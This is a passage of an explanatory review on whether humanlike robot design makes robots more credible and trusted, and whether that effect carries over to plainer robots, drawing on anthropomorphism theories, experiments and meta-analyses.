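# Humanlike appearance and the credibility of robots, and whether the effect carries over to robots that do not look human

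## What the question asks and the ideas behind it

A robot's credibility is the extent to which people believe what it tells them. It matters wherever a robot gives information or advice, for instance as a tutor, a guide or an assistant in a care home. Designers often give these robots a head, a face, arms or a gaze that follows the person in front of them, partly in the hope that people will treat the robots as they usually treat one another. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) reports that researchers in human–robot interaction have linked a humanlike appearance to higher ratings of a robot's intelligence, likeability, trustworthiness and credibility.

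However, many useful robots cannot look human because their shape depends on their job, such as lifting patients or sorting parcels. In *Generalisation of Anthropomorphic Stereotype*, Zanatto, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) proposed that people might accept a plainer robot more readily if they had met a humanlike one first.

The question has two parts that need separate answers. The first, appearance, is whether a robot's own humanlike features make it more credible. The second, generalisation, is whether some of that gain carries over when a person later meets a robot without those features. Researchers can study appearance by comparing how far people believe a humanlike robot and a plain one. To study generalisation, they have to keep the plain robot the same and vary what people met before it, as Zanatto and colleagues did at Plymouth University. A clear advantage for humanlike robots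 would not show that the effect generalises, since a face might add credibility only while the person is looking at it.

Generalisation also requires people to regard the two machines as the same kind of thing. Zanatto and colleagues illustrate this with the moon, whose markings look a little like a face. Someone who saw the moon before any other body in the sky might come to think of all such bodies as humanlike, including Mars, which has no face. Someone who saw Mars first might be less inclined to see a person in the moon. Neither would happen unless the observer put the moon and Mars in the same category. Similarly, a person who groups a small walking humanoid with toys and a factory robot with power tools has no reason to carry an impression from one to the other.

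The Plymouth researchers assumed that their two machines belonged to one broad category. The assumption is plausible for people who have never dealt with a robot and only loosely know what one is. Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues (2015), in *Anthropomorphism*, argue that almost everything participants in these studies know about robots comes from the media, where robots typically want to be like humans or set out to kill or enslave them. Newcomers therefore probably arrive at the laboratory with a category already in mind, and some of its human associations are unflattering.

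### Humanlike design and human attribution

Researchers have often used "anthropomorphic" to describe both robots that look human and the way people think about them. Phillips and de Visser distinguish humanlikeness, the degree to which a robot's makers have built in elements that imitate human features, processes or behaviour, from anthropomorphism, the process by which an observer attributes human traits or mental states to something that is not human.

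They give the example of a robot that has eyes and moves away when a person approaches. One observer may conclude that the robot is frightened, and another that it is politely making room. A third, who knows how engineers design robots, may see the eyes as a device for putting people at ease and attribute no feelings or manners to the robot. The observers anthropomorphize the robot differently even though its humanlikeness is the same in each case.

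Humanlikeness includes voice, gesture, movement and conversational habits as well as looks, and different features seem to lead people to attribute different qualities to robots. Phillips and de Visser cite work in which facial features led people to credit robots with feelings, social understanding and a sense of right and wrong, while arms, legs and hands had more to do with the ability to act on the physical world. An experiment that compares one "humanlike" robot with one "mechanical" robot may therefore find a difference without showing which feature caused it.

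Because design and attribution can come apart, Phillips and de Visser cross them to get four possible outcomes.

| | Humanlike design | Non-humanlike design |
|---|---|---|
| People attribute human traits | Aligned anthropomorphism: a robot with a face and gestures strikes people as having intentions | Emergent anthropomorphism: people credit a plain machine or a computer program with intentions |
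| People do not attribute human traits | Humanlike design misalignment: the human features are incomplete or inconsistent, and people are unmoved by them | Appropriate non-human interpretation: people take a machine for a machine |

Generalisation, if it happens, is one way of producing emergent anthropomorphism. Phillips and de Visser explain emergent anthropomorphism by ordinary habits of inference, such as reading purpose into the path of a mobile robot. An earlier meeting with a humanlike robot would be a further cause, and an experimenter has to show that it makes people read more into a plain machine than they otherwise would.

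Researchers disagree about how seriously people mean it when they attribute mental states to robots. Many hold that a person can describe a robot as wanting something without believing that it has wants, much as people describe the motives of animated triangles. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, doubts that the description and the belief separate so cleanly, because on a plausible reading, attributing a belief to a robot already involves some commitment to that belief's existence. This matters for credibility because a person who only speaks of a robot as if it had a mind has less reason to defer to its opinion than one who thinks it knows something.

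Credibility is also distinct from trust, the willingness to rely on an agent. A visitor may believe what a museum robot says about the date of a vase and still not want it to carry the vase. Researchers often measure credibility and trust together, and both differ from anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to an agent. Phillips and de Visser treat anthropomorphism as a probable link between a robot's human features and how people respond to it.

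The last step in that chain may not always hold, because people do not believe other people about everything. Phillips and de Visser also describe automation research in which people expect machines to be consistent and free of error. Such people might accept the answer to a sum more readily from a metal box than from a robot with a friendly face. A theory of why people humanise robots therefore does not, by itself, explain why people believe them.

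### Why people might treat a machine as a person

Robot researchers often start from *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), which argues that people reason about unfamiliar things from what they know about humans, because they know far more about humans than about any other kind of agent. They do this more when that knowledge comes to mind easily and seems to apply, and a human shape makes both more likely. Zlotowski and colleagues add that people rely on this knowledge until they understand the thing itself well enough.

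Two motives strengthen the tendency to anthropomorphise, and neither depends on how the machine looks. One is the wish to understand and predict what an agent will do. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, reported five studies in which people anthropomorphised a nonhuman agent more when the experimenters made it seem less predictable. The other is the wish for company. Phillips and de Visser describe a study in which people who felt more cut off from others attributed more supportive traits, such as thoughtfulness, to pets.

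For a robot that does not look human, this account predicts less anthropomorphism on average, with exceptions when the machine behaves puzzlingly or the person is lonely. It also gives a reason to expect the order of encounters to matter, since someone who has just dealt with a humanlike robot may still have knowledge of humans in mind when a plain robot appears. That effect would not depend on people seeing both machines as robots, so it should also make a talking lamp encountered next more credible. The account predicts an opposite effect too, because people may learn from the first robot what robots are like and so have less need to reason from humans when they meet another.

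In *Faces in the Clouds*, a theory of religion, the anthropologist Guthrie (1993) instead explains anthropomorphism as a strategy of perception. He argues that the world is ambiguous, so people have to interpret it, and they do best to bet on whichever interpretation would matter most if it were true. Usually that is the presence of another human. The same strategy applies to other risks. For example, a hiker is in less danger after mistaking a boulder for a bear than after mistaking a bear for a boulder.

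The logic is that of a wager. Let p be the probability that the thing is what it appears to be, G the gain from acting on a correct guess, and C the loss from a false alarm. The guess is worth acting on whenever p × G is larger than (1 − p) × C. If the gain is a hundred times the loss, this holds at any probability above about 1 per cent. People who follow such a rule will see humans in many places where there are none.

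Guthrie rejects the idea that people fall back on self-knowledge because it is their most reliable knowledge. He thinks they know themselves no more reliably than they know other things. This objection is weaker against Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, because their account depends on which knowledge comes to mind and seems to apply, and inaccurate knowledge can do both. The two accounts still disagree about what anthropomorphism is for. According to Zanatto and colleagues, Epley holds that it gives people a simpler picture of an unknown agent, while Guthrie holds that people project the most complex organisation they can onto whatever they see, as long as its features do not directly rule that out.

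The last condition determines the prediction for a plain robot. If its form is ambiguous, people should see something like a person. If its form cannot be taken for human, adding humanlike features such as a shifting gaze should have little effect. People make the wager separately for each object they see, so it gives no obvious reason why a robot they met ten minutes earlier should matter, unless that meeting changed how they interpret the ambiguous parts of the next one. Guthrie's strategy is also about noticing people rather than believing them, and someone who takes a shadow in an alley for a man does not therefore trust him.

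A third line of work began with computers. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people automatically apply social rules to machines that give off social cues, a position known as "computers are social actors". Its proponents reasoned that human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures behaved socially, and have had no time to develop a separate response to machines. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, explains that they considered this response unconscious and did not think it required anthropomorphism, which they defined as a conscious belief that the machine has human characteristics.

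The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer presented students with facts, tested them, and displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students then evaluated it on the same computer and others on an identical one in another room, with ten students in each group. Those who used the same computer gave it higher average scores, 5.6 against 4.5, much as people are kinder to an interviewer who asks about himself. The review *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* (2017) describes similar results, including that people preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with a computer that shared their team's colour.

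The 1994 computer had no face and no voice, and the experimenters kept the word "I" out of its text. If people were polite to that computer, a robot does not need to look human for people to treat it socially. On this view, people will respond socially from the start to a plain robot that speaks, takes turns and offers opinions. A humanlike body would add further cues and might strengthen the response, but people would not need to meet a humanlike robot first.

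Heyselaar's experiment weakens the claim that the response is automatic and permanent. She repeated the 1994 procedure with 132 people, and the two groups gave the same average score, 5.7. Her sample was more than six times as large as the original two groups combined, so chance is unlikely to explain the failure to replicate. She suggests that the effect applies to technology that people find new. She acknowledges that participants may instead have been polite in both rooms because they now assume all computers share data.

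Researchers have since disagreed about how much of the theory still holds. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) notes the failed replication but still expects people to treat chatbots socially, because chatbots are new and give richer social cues than desktop computers. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a revision in which people with long experience of machines develop separate "human-media" scripts and stop using their scripts for humans. Because these scripts apply to machines as a category, people could use them with one robot after another, whether or not any of them looked human. The revision also suggests that results from people who have never met a robot, like those in the Plymouth study, may not hold for people who work beside one every day.

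### Stereotypes and the category of robots

None of these theories was meant to explain how a judgement about one machine carries over to another. For that, Zanatto and colleagues turned to research on stereotypes. A stereotype is a set of traits that people associate with a category, and stereotype activation occurs when recognising a member of the category brings those traits to mind. Suppose a guest at a party learns that a stranger is an accountant. She knows almost nothing else about him, so she relies on her beliefs about accountants and expects him to be careful with money and fond of order. If the first accountant she ever met was a reckless gambler, she may expect something different.

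Here, an anthropomorphic stereotype is the set of human traits and social expectations that a humanlike machine brings to mind and that people may then apply to other machines. It differs from a gender stereotype, which people apply to a robot because its own features look masculine or feminine. For example, *The Influence of Gendered Physical Attributes and Personality Traits on Robot Perception* (Grassini, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) found among 314 people that a masculine-looking robot seemed better suited than a feminine-looking one to tasks such as repairing a bike, but not to tasks such as caring for a child. An anthropomorphic stereotype concerns whether a machine seems like a person at all, and the generalisation claim is that people also apply it to robots that do not look human.

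If that claim is right, a humanlike robot should raise the credibility of a plain one that follows it, and a plain robot should lower the credibility of a humanlike one that follows. Zanatto and colleagues predicted both effects.

Much depends on how widely people generalize the traits they see in a humanlike robot. After meeting a friendly humanoid, a person may conclude that robots in general are rather like people, in which case the next robot benefits whatever it looks like. Or they may conclude that only robots with faces are rather like people, in which case a robot without a face gains nothing. The faceless robot could even be worse off, since a bare mechanical arm may look more like a tool to someone who has just chatted with a humanoid than to someone who has never seen a robot.

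## Experiments that vary how a robot looks

A humanlike robot can make a plainer one more credible only if people find the humanlike robot more credible than the plainer one. Few researchers have tested this directly by having a humanlike robot and a plain machine give people the same information and measuring how much people believe each one. Many have measured trust or liking instead, and many have shown people videos rather than actual robots. Their results conflict, partly because they asked people to judge different things.

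### Whether people believe humanlike robots more

Finkel and Krämer (2022), in *Humanoid Robots*, came close to this design in an online experiment with 338 German speakers, most of them students. Each person watched one video of about a minute, in which a young adult, a humanoid robot or a smart speaker described a 2019 reform of financial support for students in Germany. The robots were Pepper and Nao, white humanoids that researchers often use, and they gestured as they talked. The smart speakers were an Amazon Echo Show and a Google Nest Mini, which have no face or limbs. The information was correct in half of the conditions, and in the other half the presenter falsely claimed that the government was about to reverse the reform and cut payments.

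The predictions came from two ideas. The "machine heuristic" is a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine has no agenda and is therefore impartial. "Algorithm aversion" is the tendency to turn away from a machine after seeing it make a mistake, even when the human alternative also makes mistakes. Finkel and Krämer therefore expected smart speakers to be the most credible source when the information was correct and the least credible when it was false. They expected people to treat the humanoid robots more like humans, so that errors would reduce the robots' credibility less.

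Participants rated each speaker's competence, trustworthiness and goodwill, meaning how much the speaker seemed to care about the listener's interests. They rated the humans clearly higher than the robots and the smart speakers on trustworthiness and goodwill. On competence, the humans scored only 0.36 points higher than the robots on a seven-point scale, and not significantly higher than the smart speakers. Ratings of the robots and the smart speakers barely differed, and whether the information was true had no significant effect on the ratings.

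This is weak evidence against a credibility advantage for humanlike robots, because participants did not find the robots humanlike. On a scale from 1 (machinelike) to 5 (humanlike), they rated Nao 1.40 and Pepper 1.55 on average, compared with 1.39 for the Nest Mini and 1.98 for the Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen. They also judged the robots no more aware of other people's wishes and feelings than the smart speakers, and much less aware than the humans.

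In Phillips and de Visser's terms, the robots had a humanlike design, but people did not attribute human traits to them. The experiment therefore shows that a head, arms and gestures in a one-minute video may not be enough to make a robot seem like a person. It provides less evidence about how seeming like a person affects a robot's credibility.

Finkel and Krämer found that, among people who watched a robot, those who saw it as more humanlike also tended to rate it as more credible, especially in competence. The correlation held after the researchers controlled for other factors, such as how much people generally rely on technology. But it doesn't show that seeing a robot as humanlike makes it more credible, because people who were in a generous mood or liked the robot might have rated it highly on everything.

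Finkel and Krämer offer two explanations for why people found the robots less credible than humans. One is that people judge a robot as they would a person only if it resembles a human closely enough, and that Pepper and Nao do not. The other is that people will always find humans more credible than machines, whatever the machines look like, because honesty and concern for others are social qualities that people hesitate to attribute to a device. A more realistic robot would gain credibility under the first explanation but not the second. They could not tell which explanation was right because they included no robot more humanlike than Pepper.

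Asking people to rate whether a smart speaker "has my interests at heart" is also a problem. Finkel and Krämer acknowledge that psychologists wrote such questions for human sources, and suggest that future studies look at whether people actually use what a machine tells them.

*Do not fear your robot overlords*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, reports two experiments in which participants watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement containing misleading information. The statement supposedly came from a robot that looked human, mechanical or like a blend of the two. Psychologists have long used this kind of procedure to study eyewitness memory. If people later misremember the crime in a way that fits the statement, researchers can tell that it misled them without asking how credible they found its source.

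The robot's looks did not affect how much the statement misled people, even when the experiment drew their attention to how much they trusted the robot. People had been expected to believe robots that look almost human less, because earlier research had shown that such robots can make people uneasy and mistrustful. The thesis concludes that people may dislike or distrust a robot and still believe it.

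This finding is some of the most relevant evidence on credibility because it concerns the information people took from the robot rather than their opinion of it. But people can absorb a detail from a text without considering who wrote it, so the robot's appearance may have had little chance to matter. A written statement also leaves out humanlike features such as voice and gaze. The finding is therefore stronger evidence about robots as authors than about robots that talk to people face to face.

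### Trusting a robot in the home

The best evidence for humanlike design concerns trust. Holbrook, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots*, asked people how willing they would be to let a robot take care of their objects, their personal information, and living beings such as pets and children. Krishnamurthy's earlier doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Anthropomorphism on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), appears to describe the paper's three experiments in detail, along with two more.

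Krishnamurthy recruited participants online in the United States and showed them a short video in which a robot introduced itself as a household helper, with skills including cleaning, cooking, home security and babysitting. In the first two experiments the robot was always RoboThespian, a humanoid developed as a robotic actor. Some people saw it with a male face and voice, some with a female face and voice, and some with no face and a flat synthetic voice. These differences had no effect on trust. In the first experiment, which had 480 participants, people found the male version more alive than the faceless one, but they were no more willing to trust it with anything.

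Removing a robot's face did not reduce trust. Krishnamurthy's explanation is that the faceless robot was still very humanlike, since it had the same body and made the same gestures as the others. Another possibility is that a face adds qualities that matter little for housework, such as an apparent ability to feel. Krishnamurthy describes a 2012 experiment in which Gray and Wegner filmed the same robot either from the front, showing its humanlike face, or from behind, showing its wiring. People who saw the face found the robot creepier and thought it more capable of feelings such as pain and fear, but no more capable of planning and self-control.

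Krishnamurthy's third experiment, with 469 participants, added Evacbot, a robot that looked nothing like a person. It was plainly mechanical, with moving arms, and spoke in the same synthetic voice as the faceless humanoid. People who saw Evacbot also thought it less intelligent, less likeable and less alive than other participants thought the humanoids.

Holbrook and colleagues report that participants were less willing to trust the nonhumanoid robot with each of the three kinds of care. In Krishnamurthy's thesis, the gap was clearest for objects and smaller for information. For living beings, it was not statistically significant in the first test (p = .093, where the usual threshold is .05), but it became significant when Krishnamurthy combined the three humanoid versions into a single group.

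The two additional experiments in the thesis, with 475 and 473 participants, varied whether the humanoid appeared to be black or white and again included Evacbot. In both, people trusted Evacbot less with objects, but Krishnamurthy did not report a significant gap for information or living beings.

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people trusted the nonhumanoid Evacbot less because it seemed less human, and so less intelligent and likeable. People may instead have doubted that it could physically cook a meal or fold a shirt. But in a passage quoted in The Debrief's *Would You Trust a Robot with Your Secrets?*, the researchers point out that people also trusted it less with passwords and credit card numbers, and looking after those makes no physical demands.

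The argument works for the third experiment, but it depends on the gap for information, which did not appear in either of the two later experiments. The gap for chores such as cooking and cleaning reappeared in both, and that is where doubts about a robot's physical abilities should show up.

Krishnamurthy also replies that trust correlated with ratings of intelligence and likeability, which have nothing to do with hands. Those ratings accounted for part of the gap for objects in the third experiment, but in the fourth, differences in how intelligent and alive the robots seemed did not account for it. It is therefore hard to rule out that people trusted the humanoid with housework largely because it looked better equipped.

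Even if the interpretation of Holbrook and colleagues is right, their experiments measured trust and not credibility.

### When the less humanlike robot comes out ahead

Other researchers have found the opposite of what advocates of humanlike design would expect. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019) showed 99 American undergraduates a video of a student chatting with a robot, partly about college football. Half saw Nao, a humanoid robot under two feet tall. The others saw PeopleBot, a nonhumanoid robot about five feet tall, which the researchers had fitted with small speakers and long grippers to suggest arms. Both robots had the same script and voice, and Nao stood on a table so that their heads appeared at a similar height.

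Participants then ranked 14 traits by how well they applied to the robot. Seven were humanlike psychological traits, such as "thoughtful", "sympathetic" and "jealous", and seven described behaviour, such as "agile", "energetic" and "muscular". The psychological traits ranked higher for PeopleBot than for Nao. Crowell and colleagues had predicted the reverse, based on the theory of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo.

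When people rank 14 traits, moving some up moves others down, so this result does not necessarily mean that students saw the plainer robot as more like a person. Nao has legs and moves like a small person, so students may have placed "agile" and "energetic" near the top of its list. That alone would have pushed "thoughtful" and "sympathetic" down, even if they considered Nao just as thoughtful as PeopleBot. The same students also marked each of 40 adjectives as true or false of the robot, so one answer did not constrain another. The robot's appearance had no significant effect on how they marked the human adjectives in that list, such as "friendly" and "rude".

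Crowell and colleagues suggest that the result instead arose because Nao's small size made it look like a toy. They had tried to hide the difference in height, but students still seem to have noticed it, since they were more likely to pick adjectives such as "portable" for Nao. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a humanlike shape reduces anthropomorphism, and it provides no direct evidence about credibility because nobody rated how believable the robots were. It does show that two robots chosen to differ in humanlikeness will usually differ in other ways that affect people's impressions.

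A workplace field study found a clearer preference for the less humanlike robot. *Robotic Mental Well-being Coaches for the Workplace* (Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes, 2023) reports on 26 employees of a technology company who did one wellbeing exercise a week for four weeks, each with the same robot coach throughout. The two robots, QTrobot, a childlike humanoid about 90 cm tall, and Misty, a toy-like robot of 36 cm, had the same voice, facial expressions, personality and script. Employees who worked with Misty felt more connected to their coach, thought its behaviour more appropriate and had a better view of its personality.

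The University of Cambridge researchers who ran the study attribute this to people's expectations. According to the university, the most common comment was that the robot did not live up to expectations. Both robots followed a script, and employees had hoped for more of a conversation. Spitale suggested that people expect humanlike behaviour from a humanoid and so are slightly underwhelmed, whereas they expect less from a toy.

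This explanation is plausible, although the study did not test it separately. The sample was small, and the employees judged their relationship with the coach, not the truth of what it told them. Misty, like QTrobot, had an expressive face on a screen, so the study compares a more humanlike robot with a less humanlike one and does not show how people would respond to a coach with no face.

Size cannot explain both results in the same way. Being small and toy-like may have made Nao seem less of a person, but the same qualities did not hurt Misty. Toy-like robots may seem less thoughtful or sympathetic, yet be more comfortable to talk to. The Cambridge result may also reflect the technology available at the time. In 2023, Gunes thought it incredibly difficult to build a robot capable of natural conversation, and hoped that language models would help. A humanoid coach that converses fluently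 might not disappoint people in the same way.

### Behaviour and errors

In the Cambridge study, the problem with the humanoid seems to have been that its behavior did not match its appearance. This raises the question of how much appearance matters once people have seen a robot work, and especially once they have seen it go wrong.

Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes* describes an experiment that varied a robot's behaviour but not its body. Participants talked and made decisions with Pepper. In some interactions the robot behaved well and gave sensible responses, while in others the experimenters had it interrupt, make irrelevant remarks or offer badly reasoned suggestions. Half the participants met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while they spoke, and the other half met a stationary Pepper that gave comparable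 answers without the body language.

A design like this can test whether friendly manners protect a robot from the consequences of its mistakes, as Finkel and Krämer hoped a humanlike body would. According to the blog, one of the clearest findings was that the robot's reliability remained fundamental to trust and mattered more than its manners. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a Lund University thesis on robots, chatbots and voice assistants, similarly finds from studies that used video that people may base their trust in an agent less on its humanlike looks or behaviour than on how well it performs.

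Finkel and Krämer suggest that false information did no damage in their experiment because participants did not have to act on what they heard, so they could listen to a false claim about student finance without suffering any loss or blaming the speaker. The falsehood was not too subtle to explain the result. When the researchers tried out the texts on 47 other people beforehand, the false version scored 44 points lower for believability than the true one on a scale from 1 to 101.

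The two experiments also differ in the kind of error involved. Listeners can only catch a false statement about government policy if they know the policy, but anyone can tell when a robot interrupts or answers a question that nobody asked. Errors like these show that the robot is not following the conversation. They may do more harm to a humanlike robot than to a plain one, because a face and a nod suggest that the robot is listening. The smart speakers in Finkel and Krämer's videos did not give that impression, but neither they nor the robots had to respond to anyone, so the videos did not test this possibility.

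People's beliefs about who controls a robot also affect how they respond to it. Before showing the videos, Crowell and colleagues told half of their students that the robot acted on its own and the other half that a person in another room was operating it. The students who thought a person was operating the robot attributed more human social qualities to it, whichever robot they saw. The researchers suspect that these students were describing the operator rather than the robot. If so, people's responses to a robot can depend on something its appearance does not reveal.

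### What the task has to do with it

The following table shows the comparisons of appearance. Simply counting the results for and against would be a mistake, partly because the research teams used different measures.

| Study | Machines | What people judged, or what researchers measured | Which came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finkel and Krämer | Pepper or Nao against smart speakers, on video | Credibility of the speaker | Neither |
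| *Do not fear your robot overlords* | Human-looking, mechanical and blended robots | How far a false witness statement misled people | None |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Humanoids against a nonhumanoid, on video | Trust with objects, information and living beings | Humanoids |
| Krishnamurthy, two later experiments | Humanoids against a nonhumanoid, on video | The same | Humanoids, for objects only |
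| Crowell and colleagues | Nao against PeopleBot, on video | Ranking of humanlike traits | Nonhumanoid |
| *Robotic Mental Well-being Coaches for the Workplace* | QTrobot against toy-like Misty, in person | Connection with a coach and views of its behaviour | Toy-like robot |

The humanoids' most consistent advantage was in chores that involve handling things, where a robot's body is good evidence of what it can do. A humanlike body brought no measurable benefit when the task was to pass on information, which a speaker on a shelf can do as well as a robot with arms. Finkel and Krämer similarly suggest that humanoid robots may be a poor choice for simply delivering information, for instance in a shop or a video, if there is no need for touch, gesture or gaze. The idea that a humanlike body helps when it is evidence of ability fits the results after the fact, but nobody designed these experiments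 to test it. A proper test would vary the body and the task together, and would include a plain robot that visibly has the right tools for the job.

Which impressions matter also depends on the task. Across their experiments, Holbrook and colleagues found that people who thought a robot intelligent were more willing to trust it with objects and information, but not with living beings. For the care of living beings, it mattered more whether the robot seemed likeable and alive. This suggests that making a robot seem warmer and more lifelike could increase people's trust in it for babysitting but do little for bookkeeping. The distinction was less clear in Krishnamurthy's last experiment, in which only likeability predicted trust with either living beings or information. A friendlier design would also have to overcome considerable reluctance to trust robots with living beings. In the first experiment,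 where every robot was a humanoid, average trust was 4.84 out of 7 for objects and only 2.72 for people and pets.

Giving advice probably falls somewhere between these cases. People who take advice need to think that the adviser knows the answer, and sometimes also that it means well. Finkel and Krämer's participants considered the machines nearly as competent as the humans but much less trustworthy and caring. If humanlike looks can add credibility, they have more room to do so where goodwill matters, as in health or personal advice, than where people only want a fact. Pepper and Nao gained no goodwill in a one-minute video about student finance, but that subject gave them little opportunity.

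These differences matter for whether an advantage could carry over to a robot that does not look human. If people trust a humanoid to cook because they can see that it has hands, meeting it gives them no reason to think better of a robot without hands. Likeability could carry over more easily, because a person who has a pleasant conversation with one robot may expect the next one to be pleasant too, whatever its shape.

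## Results pooled across many studies

The experiments described so far used different robots, tasks and questions, so it is hard to tell which results reflect people's usual response to humanlike design. A meta-analysis estimates the average effect across many experiments. Researchers search databases for every study that meets their criteria, convert the results to a common scale and average them, usually giving larger studies more weight because chance distorts them less. One common scale is d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. If d is 0.50 in favour of a humanlike robot, the average person who met that robot rated it higher than about 69 per cent of people rated the plainer one. Another is the correlation r, where by convention 0.10 is small, 0.30 is medium and 0.50 is large.

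An average is less useful when the studies behind it disagree. Researchers call this heterogeneity and measure it with I squared, the percentage of the variation between results that reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. If ten large experiments all find a d close to 0.50, I squared will be low, and 0.50 is a good guess at what an eleventh will find. If five find 1.00 and five find zero, the average is still 0.50, but I squared is high and the average describes none of the experiments. Researchers usually regard an I squared above 75 per cent as considerable heterogeneity. They then look for moderators, which are features of the studies, such as the setting or the type of robot, that go with larger or smaller effects.

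### The average effect of humanlike design

*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) pooled 187 effect sizes from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. The studies compared robots that were more or less humanlike in how they looked, communicated, moved or were described. On average, people responded more favourably to the more humanlike robots (d = 0.50), but the benefit varied a great deal from study to study (I² = 88 per cent).

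The average effect on trust was higher, at 0.73, but its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.22 to 1.24. At the low end, the average person who met the humanlike robot would trust it more than about 59 per cent of people trusted the plainer one. At the high end, the figure would be about 89 per cent. The evidence therefore suggests that humanlike design increases trust, but the gain could be slight or very large.

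The effect on people's behaviour was smaller, at 0.32, and humanlike design had no reliable effect on how well people and robots performed tasks together. According to Technische Universität Berlin's press release *Friend or Tool?* (2021), the researchers also found no evidence that people felt safer with humanlike robots. They concluded that people do not necessarily work better with a robot they think is more intelligent or likeable.

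The moderators explain some of the variation. Humanlike design brought consistent benefits only in social settings, where the robot is a partner in an activity such as care or education. Humanlike appearance alone reliably changed how people perceived a robot, but not their attitudes or behaviour towards it. Giving a robot a name or a humanlike description had no reliable effect.

Roesler suggests that in industry, humanlike features can disguise the fact that a robot is a tool and so reduce trust. She and her colleagues had seen such negative effects in their earlier experiments. The meta-analysis found that humanlike features worked best when they served the task, as when a robot's eyes move to show what it is processing. This gives a co-worker useful information that a painted face does not provide.

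This meta-analysis has no separate category for credibility, so its figure for trust is the nearest substitute. Roesler and colleagues also excluded studies of the uncanny valley, the unease that people may feel towards robots that look almost human. Their average therefore cannot show whether the benefit continues as robots become very realistic.

Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, came closer to credibility because they searched for studies of it as well as of trust. They pooled 44 effects from 4,147 people, from research available up to May 2020. The average correlation between humanlike features and trust was between 0.14 and 0.17, or a d of roughly 0.3. Some studies reported only that a result was not significant. The lower figure counts those results as zero, and the higher one leaves them out.

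This estimate is less than half the figure for trust from Roesler and colleagues, though it lies within their wide interval. The two teams pooled different kinds of studies. Xu and colleagues counted chatbots, voice assistants and on-screen characters as social robots, excluded industrial robots, and left out studies that measured trust only through behaviour. Their result therefore describes how people rate a machine, not whether they act on what it tells them.

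The newest meta-analysis, *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025), is also much larger. It pooled 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between humanlike features and trust. Researchers usually call correlations of about 0.30 (a d of about 0.6) moderate. All three analyses found a positive average effect, which is probably small to moderate.

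Zhou, Zhao and Zhao found that humanlike features were more strongly linked to trust when the machine acted as a servant than when it was a collaborator. The link was also stronger outside organisational work than within it, except that a humanlike voice mattered more inside organisations. This broadly agrees with the Berlin finding that humanlike design helps less when a robot is there to get a job done.

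Comparing people's trust in machines with their trust in humans is another way to judge how much humanlikeness could add. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 468 effects from 146 studies in which people dealt with either a person or a machine that did the task equally well. The machines included robots, chatbots and virtual humans. People considered them less competent and less likeable than human partners, but trusted them about as much. The evidence for equal trust was strong where researchers measured behaviour, such as reliance on the partner under uncertainty, and inconclusive where they used ratings.

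If people already rely on a capable machine as much as on an equally capable person, making it more humanlike can't increase that reliance much. Ratings have more room to rise, which may be why Finkel and Krämer's participants rated human speakers more trustworthy than robots. Appearance did affect how much people liked machines. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues found that people liked machines less than human partners when the two looked different, but not reliably less when their appearance matched.

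### Which features make the difference

Xu and colleagues also calculated the average effect on trust for each kind of feature. Where the table gives two figures, the first counts unreported results as zero and the second leaves them out.

| Feature | A typical comparison | Number of effects | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Humanlike or machinelike shape | 13 or 11 | 0.10 or 0.12 |
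| Voice | Human or synthetic voice | 8 | 0.13 |
| Face | With or without eye gaze | 6 or 4 | 0.17 or 0.28 |
| Movement | Gestures or other movement | 8 or 4 | 0.20 or 0.31 |
| Language | Warm or neutral wording | 7 | 0.22 |

Appearance had the smallest effect on trust, and its confidence interval included zero. The larger studies of appearance tended to find larger effects, so the average fell to about 0.06 when Xu and colleagues gave every study equal weight. I squared was below 2 per cent, so the weak average does not seem to come from large gains in some studies cancelling out large losses in others. However, the 13 studies averaged only about 70 participants each, and a set of small studies can easily miss real differences.

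The ranking of the other features is less secure, and including a few different studies could change it. One of the seven language comparisons was between a robot that made errors and one that did not, which is a difference in performance more than in humanlikeness. Its correlation with trust was 0.33. In the voice category, a single study of a virtual assistant called Prosper supplied 640 of the 1,456 participants and found a correlation of only about 0.07.

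Even so, other research supports the weak result for appearance. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao report that movement, personality and voice correlate moderately with trust, but do not include appearance among these factors. Roesler and colleagues found that appearance alone changed how people perceived robots without reliably changing attitudes or behaviour. Likewise, in the Wellington experiments on witness statements, a robot's looks did not affect how much people believed it.

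The finding matters for generalisation because a plain robot can also move, speak and choose its words well. If much of a humanlike robot's advantage comes from its behaviour, a plain robot that behaves the same way has part of that advantage even with people who have never met a humanlike one.

### Near-human robots and the uncanny valley

Xu and colleagues suggest several explanations for the weak effect of appearance, including that some of the robots made people uneasy. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, from an industrial arm to a slightly humanoid robot, but that liking drops sharply when a robot looks almost human. He called this drop the uncanny valley. Mori expected liking to rise again as robots became indistinguishable from people, and he expected movement to deepen the valley, so that an android would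 be more disturbing when it moved than when it stood still.

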